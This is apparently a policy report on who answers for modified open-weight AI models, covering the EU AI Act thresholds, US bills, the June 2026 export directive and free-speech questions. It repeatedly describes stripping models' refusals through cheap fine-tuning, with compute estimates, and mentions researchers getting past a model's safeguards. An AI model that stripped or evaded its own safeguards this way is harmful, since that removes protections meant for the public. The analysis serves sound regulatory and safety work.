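### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

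Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, wrote the November review. It adapts a general framework for managing AI risks to open-weight models. The framework relies heavily on checking users and filtering their requests, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do, so most of the risk management has to happen before release.

Before training, the developer should filter hazardous material out of the data and estimate how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Before release, it should attack its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and it should try the full range of changes a modifier might make, including merging and quantization. It should also give outside auditors full access to the weights and compare the model with what people can already obtain.

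The developer then jointly assesses where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what an expert could modify it to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues recommend a lower threshold for treating an ability as dangerous in an open model than in a closed one, because anyone may use an open model and its safeguards may not last. The developer uses this assessment to place the model in one of three zones.

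- **Green.** The risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm. The developer may publish the weights.
- **Yellow.** The risk is tolerable only with precautions. The developer may give access to vetted researchers, host the model itself, or release it in stages.
- **Red.** The model crosses a line such as serious help with biological weapons. The developer suspends the release.

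Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders some time but did not stop the public from gaining the ability to write attacks, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed in October.

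The framework puts the steps in a sensible order, but a developer could follow it and still publish almost anything. It gives no scores that separate the zones and has the developer make a "holistic judgment" about its own product. METR faced the same difficulty because OpenAI had not published its threshold for High. A regulator that adopted the zones would need to write down the limits and let someone other than the developer assign models to zones.

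If a model is found to be red after its release, Tse and colleagues can recommend only measures for the rest of society to take, because the developer no longer controls the copies.

### Hubs, cloud providers and deployers

Other companies still handle many of the copies. Model hubs such as Hugging Face distribute weights, cloud providers rent out the computers that run them, and commercial deployers build them into products. Each could ask for a certificate at a different point.

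| Company | What it could see | What it could refuse | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Uploaded weights and documents, accounts, download counts | Uploads, or downloads by unverified users | Private changes, and copies passed on elsewhere |
| Cloud provider | Customer's identity, payment, amount and duration of computing | Customers, large jobs, or unapproved models on managed services | Work on privately owned machines, and often the contents of rented ones |
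| Commercial deployer | The chosen model, users' questions and the answers | Uncertified models, particular users or requests | Anyone who runs the weights without a deployer |

Hubs are well placed to slow the spread of models stripped of their safeguards. Hubs already have content policies, but Casper and colleagues note that they struggle to find and remove models that violate them. Running 1,000 safety prompts on each of the 3.2 million models on Hugging Face would mean judging 3.2 billion answers. Testing only the 44,000 or so models that account for nearly all downloads would reduce this to about 44 million, which is feasible with automated judges. Hubs could also require a certificate before publishing altered versions of the most capable models.

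Both measures depend on Hugging Face knowing where a model came from. Researchers can sometimes infer a model's parent from its weights, or detect a hidden watermark in them, but a determined uploader can defeat these methods. An uploader whom Hugging Face turns away can also post the file on another site.

A hub could restrict downloads as well as uploads. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, suggests that some future weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. This would be the closest equivalent to a certificate for fine-tuners, and it would suit a research hospital or a security company. But it works only if the weights have never been public, and it stops working once an approved user leaks them or somebody steals them. The hub would also need very good security, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed.

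Cloud providers have more power over the largest models. At four bits per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so it needs at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them, and more to fine-tune them. Few people own such equipment. A provider could ask anyone renting that much of it for identification and perhaps a certificate. But the provider would have trouble telling what the customer was doing, because businesses rent computers on the understanding that the provider will not read their data. Managed services, such as hosted fine-tuning, are easier to supervise.

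Cloud checks on who modifies a model become less effective as small models improve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that continues, cloud checks on today's most capable models will delay private modification of similarly capable models by about a year.

Commercial deployers are the easiest to regulate, since they have customers, assets and addresses. They can also spot a model's mistakes in use and replace the model. A hospital that buys a fine-tuned medication tool could require a certified modifier and test results for that version, much as an airline requires documentation for the parts it fits. This requirement would not stop an attacker, who can use a modified model without going through a deployer.

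Governments can apply the same pressure that customers do. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order excluding DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert (2026) noted in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that it was unclear how the order would affect models that other companies had fine-tuned from DeepSeek's or trained on its outputs. A supplier may not know whether its model was trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

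## European rules: a compute threshold and a ban by purpose

The European Union's AI Act makes some people who modify AI models legally responsible for the result, as American law does with companies that remanufacture medical devices, but it does not certify modifiers. The Act calls the responsible party the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A modifier can become the provider of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, by using a great deal of computing power to change it. Changing a high-risk system, such as a tool for choosing job applicants, can also make the modifier its provider if the system's original assessment did not cover the change.

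### One third of the original compute

The AI Act does not state when fine-tuning a general-purpose model makes someone its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a modifier becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

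The Commission's main indicator of such a change is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP. If C is the compute that trained the original model and M is the compute used to modify it, the modifier crosses the line when

M > C/3

If the original developer has not disclosed C, the compute used to train the original model, and the modifier cannot estimate it, the modifier uses a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is one third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable, and the Commission generally treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP.

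A company can estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For many language models it can instead use the approximation

C ≈ 6PD

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. The estimate needs to be accurate only to within 30%. Since P stays the same when someone fine-tunes a whole model, the modifier reaches the line by training on about a third as much text as the original developer did.

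Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and its original training took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The modifications below are invented.

| Modification | Training text | Compute | Compared with the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the model's refusals | 1 million tokens | 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 28 million times below |
| Learning a company's style from its emails | 100 million tokens | 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 280,000 times below |
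| Learning specialist biology | 10 billion tokens | 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2,800 times below |
| Retraining on a vast new collection of text | 30 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Above |

An H100, a common data-centre chip, would need about 20 minutes at half its peak speed to do the arithmetic for removing the refusals, although a model this large would have to be spread over several chips. Reaching the threshold would take 10,000 of these chips about 39 days. Even if the modifier did not know the original figure and had to use the lower fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴, removing the refusals would take less than one five-millionth of that amount.

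The Commission's 2025 draft guidelines proposed a much lower threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, whatever the size of the original model, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. That would have covered the biology training in the table but not the removal of refusals, which takes 5,000 times less compute than the threshold. A threshold low enough to cover refusal removal would also cover the company that trained a model on its emails, because that harmless training takes 100 times as much compute as removing refusals.

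### What the new provider must do

A modifier who exceeds the compute threshold and puts the model on the EU market must document the change for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. These duties cover only the modification, including any new training data, so the modifier does not have to reconstruct how someone else trained the original model. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

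The duties are heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified version has it too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The guidelines limit the paperwork to the modification, but they do not limit these duties that way, and it is hard to see how they could, since the danger comes from the whole model.

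When a customer fine-tunes a model through a host's service, it may be unclear which of them is the modifier. The Commission decides case by case and says control of the weights may matter, so the law may treat the host as having changed its own model. In that case, the change is part of the original model's lifecycle and does not create a new provider.

### Why the threshold misses safeguard removal

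The European Commission set the threshold high so that the vast majority of developers could build on existing models without an excessive burden, according to its *General FAQ*. According to the guidelines, a modification this large probably changes a model in ways its original developer could not have foreseen, and probably uses enough new data to raise copyright questions. The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more compute when the model is larger, so a fixed threshold would have penalised people who modify large models.

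The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications now reach the compute threshold. It expects the number to grow as modifiers use more compute, and says it may change its approach. Williams and colleagues had already reported in March 2025 that the EU's AI Office expected very few modifiers to have these duties.

Compute is a reasonable but rough measure of how much a model has learned. A company that adds a third to a frontier model's training compute has probably made the model more capable, and it can afford compliance staff. But a model needs to learn almost nothing new to stop refusing harmful requests, and a handful of examples can be enough. The threshold therefore doesn't cover the modification that makes a frontier model more dangerous with the least compute.

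Quantization and merging also use little compute. The guidelines count the training behind merged weights towards the combined model's total, but it is unclear whether someone who merges two models must count it towards the one-third threshold. The guidelines also do not settle whether a modifier must add up a series of smaller changes. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises modifiers to keep a running total in case they must. Even a running total would not cover a chain of unrelated modifiers who each stay below the threshold.

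The Commission has some room to act against a dangerous modification that uses little compute. Its main test is whether the modification significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, while one third of the compute is only an indication. It could argue that removing a frontier model's refusals alters its systemic risk, however little compute that takes. But according to the FAQ, modifiers become providers "specifically" when they exceed one third, so a modifier could fairly object if the Commission later applied a different test. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

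A regulator could instead look at how a modification changes a model's behaviour. In *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) discuss comparing a model's abilities or individual answers before and after modification, as well as using compute and data as proxies. A behavioural test could detect that a modification had removed a model's refusals, but every modifier would have to run it to find out whether the rules applied, whereas estimating compute takes a few minutes.

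Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a compute threshold with a check on whether the change creates or increases a risk. They imagine an organisation that uses hate speech to fine-tune a model with systemic risk. The resulting chatbot is not a high-risk system under the Act, and the original developer did not do the fine-tuning, so nobody has to assess the new danger unless the organisation itself becomes a provider. They use the example to argue that the law must cover some modifiers, but such a small fine-tuning job would be far below the Commission's compute threshold, so the gap remains.

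### Who answers for smaller changes

Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible for a model when a modification falls below the compute threshold, unless the modifier releases the model under its own name. The Act does not require the modifier to tell the original provider what it has done, so the provider could be responsible for changes it doesn't know about. Orrick suggests that providers address this in their contracts, with duties to report modifications, rights to audit them, limits on what customers may change, and compensation if the provider has to pay a fine.

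A hosting company can put such terms in its contracts, but they can cause problems for developers of open-weight models. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk from some of the documentation duties, provided that anyone may use, modify and redistribute the models. A developer that allowed only certified parties to modify its model would lose the exemption. It could keep the exemption while checking users' identities for safety, if the checks do not discriminate unfairly, and while forbidding certain dangerous uses. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the Act does not discourage developers from requiring certificates for those models, where certificates would matter most.

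Modifiers may also have to pay for harm. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes its manufacturer under the EU's revised product liability law. They want the threshold for this to match the one for becoming a provider under the AI Act. If courts agreed and adopted the Commission's one-third threshold for both, nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model would avoid liability as a manufacturer too. A test that also considered risk would make more of them liable.

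### Substantial changes to high-risk systems

The rules for high-risk systems apply regardless of compute. A system is a model plus the other components people need to use it, such as an interface. High-risk systems include those for hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

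A third party who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider and must have the changed system assessed again. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, a modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules says companies need not repeat tests on aspects the modification did not affect.

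CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then feeds it attendance records and performance reviews to rank existing employees for promotion, and adds a feature that judges applicants from videos. These changes would probably make the retailer the provider. If the retailer only retrained the model on the last 12 months of applications, its status would be less clear, because the new version might treat some groups of applicants worse. Even lowering the cut-off score for the shortlist, with no new training, could change the risk.

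A modifier can become a provider without changing the model's weights. If a company builds a recruitment tool on a general chatbot, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chatbot's purpose. The outcome is less clear when personnel staff use the chatbot to summarise a few CVs. Hacker and Holweg think that running even a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening makes the employer a provider. CERRE considers such cases uncertain and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers.

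Changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This exemption resembles the FDA's advance approval of changes to medical devices. The exemption also covers systems that keep learning in use, as long as they stay within the limits set at the start. A provider can therefore spare itself and its customers later assessments by describing a wide range of changes in the original one, but it then has more to assess before it can sell the system.

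A planned change to one system can still make another perform worse. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second, which uses those scores, to warn staff when patients deteriorate afterwards. An approved update makes the risk scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the warning system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may perform worse. No one has substantially modified either system, so neither provider has to repeat its assessment.

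These rules fit the case of the hospital that turns doctors' notes into medication lists much better than the one-third rule does. If the hospital's tool counted as a high-risk medical device, the hospital would have to show that the finished system was accurate, however little fine-tuning it had done. The rules would do little about a general chatbot that never refuses requests, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose, and answering any request is not a purpose on the high-risk list.

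### What applies now

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order its withdrawal from the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

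The high-risk rules do not apply yet. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them as part of a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)). They will apply to uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026 (European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated that month). It covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, so it is the closest thing in the European rules to a standard for certifying an organisation.

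### Bans that depend on purpose

The Digital Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Because they depend on what a system is for or can readily do, they apply to a cheaply fine-tuned model as much as to one that took months to train.

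According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), nobody may put a system on the market if its intended purpose is to produce images covered by the bans. A company also breaks the law if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from its system without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against this. A company that sells a general image generator therefore has to maintain its safeguards, but it does not automatically break the law just because someone could remove them by extensive fine-tuning.

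The bans apply to systems, and the Act does not treat a model on its own as a system, so it is unclear whether someone who uploads only a file of modified weights to a model hub would violate the bans. The ban on use also applies only to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons. Their conduct is left to national criminal law.

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, targeted the model itself. Williams and colleagues describe its new offence as criminalising AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. As introduced, the bill covered people who made, adapted, possessed or supplied such a tool, with a maximum sentence of five years. A person who trained a small adapter for this purpose on a home computer would have committed the offence even without sharing the adapter. The offence would not have applied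 to the travel company with its emails, however much compute it used.

The main difficulty is proving what a model is for. A collection of illegal training images or an advertisement for the finished model would be strong evidence, but someone who had removed all of a model's refusals could more plausibly claim another purpose. Purpose is also a much better test for abuse images, which have almost no legitimate use, than for hacking, because people who defend software may also use models that attack it.

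Banning a purpose can also obstruct safety work. To learn whether its image model can produce abuse material, a developer has to try to generate some, and any images that result are illegal. In November 2025 the British government proposed to let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to do this testing. The EU's ban on systems that produce such material likewise makes an exception where national law provides a defence.

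A ban on models optimised to help build biological weapons would need a similar exception, because OpenAI made such a model when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to test how dangerous it could become. Britain's authorised testers are the closest equivalent in these laws to certified parties. Their authorisation would let a few named organisations do something that is a crime for everyone else, so people who modify models for ordinary reasons would not need a licence.

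## American proposals: licensed auditors and export licences

The United States has no federal licence for people who fine-tune AI models, and none of the main proposals before Congress would create one. Those proposals cover the companies that train the largest models and the auditors who check them. In June 2026 the government briefly required a licence for foreigners to use two models, and the company that ran them switched them off for everyone.

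### California's SB 1047

The first big American dispute over responsibility for modified models was about California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that passed the legislature in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. The bill required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

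That duty extended to copies that other people had fine-tuned. A modifier became responsible instead only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. The compute threshold was close to the one the European Commission later chose, a third of the original training compute, but SB 1047 was much clearer about smaller changes. If a developer published a covered model's weights and someone else removed the model's refusals for $50, the developer might be held responsible for a resulting attack.

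Meta and other opponents objected that nobody can control what strangers do with published weights. An early version of the bill had no spending cut-off, so the original developer would have been responsible for modifiers no matter how much they spent. Wiener added the cut-off after developers complained. Supporters replied that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and that only the developer can do anything about a model before its release. The two sides also disagreed about what the bill covered. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that it would "outlaw open models", while *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* argued that it covered no existing open model and would not cover most future ones.

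The dispute was about models that become dangerous once someone removes their safeguards. Before release, a developer could have fine-tuned its own model for harm, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss, to see how dangerous it became. Finding little danger could have shown reasonable care. If the developer had found serious danger, it would probably have had to keep the weights private, because no known safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning. Supporters thought this was the right result, but opponents thought it amounted to a ban on the strongest open models.

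Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it judged models by size and cost, although a smaller specialised model might be just as dangerous. California, New York and Illinois have since passed milder laws that mainly require the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, found that nearly all the state and foreign rules it examined also require developers to protect their model weights from unauthorised access.

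### The FRONTIER Act and its auditors

In July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in the House. According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), they drew it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

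| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an outside auditor every year |
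| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation |

The bill would license only independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that assess whether a developer's safety practices are good enough. An applicant would have to show the Commerce Department that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, methods and staff qualifications. A licensed organisation could subcontract specialised work but, like an aircraft repair station, would remain responsible for the result.

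The organisation would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide a bad one. The bill also covers models the developer uses only internally.

The standard is vague. The organisation must judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a developer meets this standard, whereas they could test whether an X-ray model detects 88% of collapsed lungs.

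The bill gives auditors a reason to be strict, because an auditor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The auditor would keep its licence only if it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. But auditors would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another reason to be careful.

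A developer could release a model without a favourable report, though later regulations could require the developer to correct some problems. If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The Navy's SUBSAFE auditors have more power, because their office can itself halt a submarine's certification.

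### What the bill does about modified weights

The FRONTIER Act classes unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, along with theft of the weights and loss of control over the model. If an intruder or a rogue employee secretly retrained a closed model, its developer would have to tell the government within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

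This would do little about open-weight models. The licence for gpt-oss lets anyone modify it, so removing its refusals would not be an unauthorised modification, however dangerous the result. Even with a closed model, the reporting duty falls on the developer, and the bill sets no penalty for the person who changed the weights.

The sponsors may not have given this part much attention, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists access to weights and theft of weights as incidents but omits modification. Anthropic (2026), in its proposals for a federal law, would count only modifications that are unauthorised, deliberate and malicious. That would exclude an engineer who carelessly fine-tuned the wrong version of a model, which is the sort of mistake Portsmouth Naval Shipyard would investigate.

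Under the bill, releasing a model's weights or offering customers a new way to fine-tune it can count as a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would have to publish the results of that assessment by the time it made the change. This is a sensible moment for scrutiny, but the developer would not need permission to proceed. The Commerce Department could also order a very large developer to undergo an extra assessment after such a change.

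The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. An order could apply to particular people, purposes or means of access, so the Secretary could stop a host from offering fine-tuning to anyone except named organisations. This is the closest the bill comes to restricting modification to certified parties, but it would be an emergency measure, with no procedure for a hospital or software company to qualify in advance.

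Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover every version anyone had made from the model by fine-tuning, quantization or merging, and later models trained substantially on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. The order would probably not bind a hobbyist who had downloaded the weights and was working alone, even though it covered the hobbyist's model. It might bind a model hub that kept distributing the weights for the developer.

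### Who is left out

Almost no one who fine-tunes a model would have duties under the FRONTIER Act. The more natural reading of the bill is that a developer must itself have used more than 10²⁶ operations of compute. The drafting leaves some doubt, though, because the bill adds together the compute from the original training and later fine-tuning when measuring a model. A hospital that fine-tuned a frontier model for an hour might therefore count as having trained a model that exceeds the threshold. Even then, it would have only the lowest tier's duties and would not need a licensed auditor.

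The threshold could also become less suitable over time. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise it but not lower it. Anthropic points out in its proposals that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on what models can do.

States could not easily fill the gap. The bill would forbid them to impose new disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks, or to make certification a condition of training or releasing a model. It defines a developer broadly enough to include someone who trains an existing model further. California could still regulate how a hospital uses its medication tool, but it probably could not require a certificate for fine-tuning models that might help someone build a weapon.

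The bill has made little progress. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the science committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that month that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Semafor judged that only a different bill, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting, had a chance of passing before 2027. The current Congress ends in early January, when any bill that has not passed lapses.

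### Testing models the way the FAA tests aircraft

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier models should have to pass technical tests, as aircraft do, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any model that fails. An outside tester would assess four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects.

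According to Quartz (2026), the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. That compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, so it would cover more models, but the financial tests would still exclude nearly everyone who modifies models.

Amodei's proposal includes an equivalent of aviation's type certificate, but not of the mechanic's certificate, the repair station's certificate or the supplemental type certificate that Tamarack needed for its winglets. Once a model had passed, modifying it would not require the government's permission. People could alter an open-weight model as soon as it was approved, and the approval would not account for those changes unless the test had included fine-tuning for harm.

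Anthropic later circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft requires outside evaluators to assess large developers, but its evaluators need only register with the Commerce Department and can certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). His concern is reasonable because the company paying for an audit benefits if the audit is easy to pass.

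The draft would also make it hard to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and the court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer and its users. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that no other agency or official could suspend a model. Hashim did say the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape their developer's control.

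Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would rewrite the part of its draft bill that overrides state laws, which he called "not precise enough". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted in law. Critics of both bills might suspect the large developers of writing rules that suit them.

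### The export directive of June 2026

The Trump administration at first preferred cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary mechanism for AI companies to work with the government on deploying frontier models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), but did not set up a licensing system.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on one company, Anthropic. In a letter received at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5, which was on general release, or Claude Mythos 5, a more restricted model. The requirement applied to foreigners living in the United States, citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

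An American company had told officials that researchers could get past Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The letter gave no details of the government's concern.

Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers that day. Mayer Brown reports that the company said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice. An email address and a credit card do not reveal a person's citizenship, and a business customer may have employees from dozens of countries sharing one account.

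On 26 June the government exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the order's requirement for Mythos 5. The partners included American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the government lifted the requirement for both models, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

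The directive's legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters requiring export licences, usually for sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's powers. If remote use counts as an export, remote fine-tuning by a foreign customer presumably does too.

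If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, the government would probably have had to use its emergency procedure instead. The bill makes that procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and it requires a description of the danger and the conditions for lifting the order.

The episode shows the risk of trying to control AI by checking who each user is. Anthropic put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a check of 200 million users would be wrong about 200,000 people. A host with 500 fine-tuning customers and the same error rate would expect at most one mistake, and it could spend an hour on each applicant. Checking the people who modify a model is therefore much more practical than checking everyone who uses it, provided the host collects the necessary information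 in advance.

The exemption for trusted partners is also a better model than the original order. The government approved organisations, and each organisation could then give access to its own staff, whatever their nationality. The FAA similarly certifies a repair station, which then keeps the list of people who may sign for its work. Nationality was a poor guide to danger, since it excluded Anthropic's own Canadian engineers but no American, even one with a criminal record.

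Anthropic could obey within hours only because both models were closed. The developer of an open-weight model could have switched off only its own service.

China has taken a different approach to remote use. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. An American company could therefore keep fine-tuning the Qwen models it had already downloaded, but its access to the weights of future Chinese models might depend on a licence from Beijing.

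### Are weights speech?

A federal licence to modify models could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Courts treat a requirement to get official permission before speaking as a prior restraint, and they are far more suspicious of it than of punishment afterwards. Whether the licence raises this problem depends on whether training a model, or publishing its weights, counts as speech.

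The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government insisted on an export licence. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, but stressed that it was not treating all software as expressive. The court withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before those judges ruled. Another appeal court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

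The government can still regulate code that is protected as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeal court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against publishing it because the order targeted what the program did.

Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare in 2024 that the First Amendment gives no general right to distribute them. But researchers study and exchange weights to learn how models work, and a person who fine-tunes a model to write frank political satire makes expressive choices. A rule against removing a model's refusals would be hard to separate from the content of its answers. The government could argue, as in *Corley*, that it was regulating a function if the rule applied only to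 models that can produce working attack code, but that argument would be much weaker if the rule also stopped people from making a model that tells rude jokes.

Modifying a model may also call for different treatment from publishing its weights. A researcher who wants to publish weights has a stronger free-speech claim than a hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own wards. The hospital is mostly doing professional work, and the Supreme Court accepted in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) that states may regulate professional conduct even when it incidentally involves speech.

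Even if weights are speech, a licence might survive with suitable procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required three protections:

- The censor must decide within a short, fixed time.
- A censor who wants to forbid a film must go to court and prove that the law does not protect it.
- The court must decide promptly.

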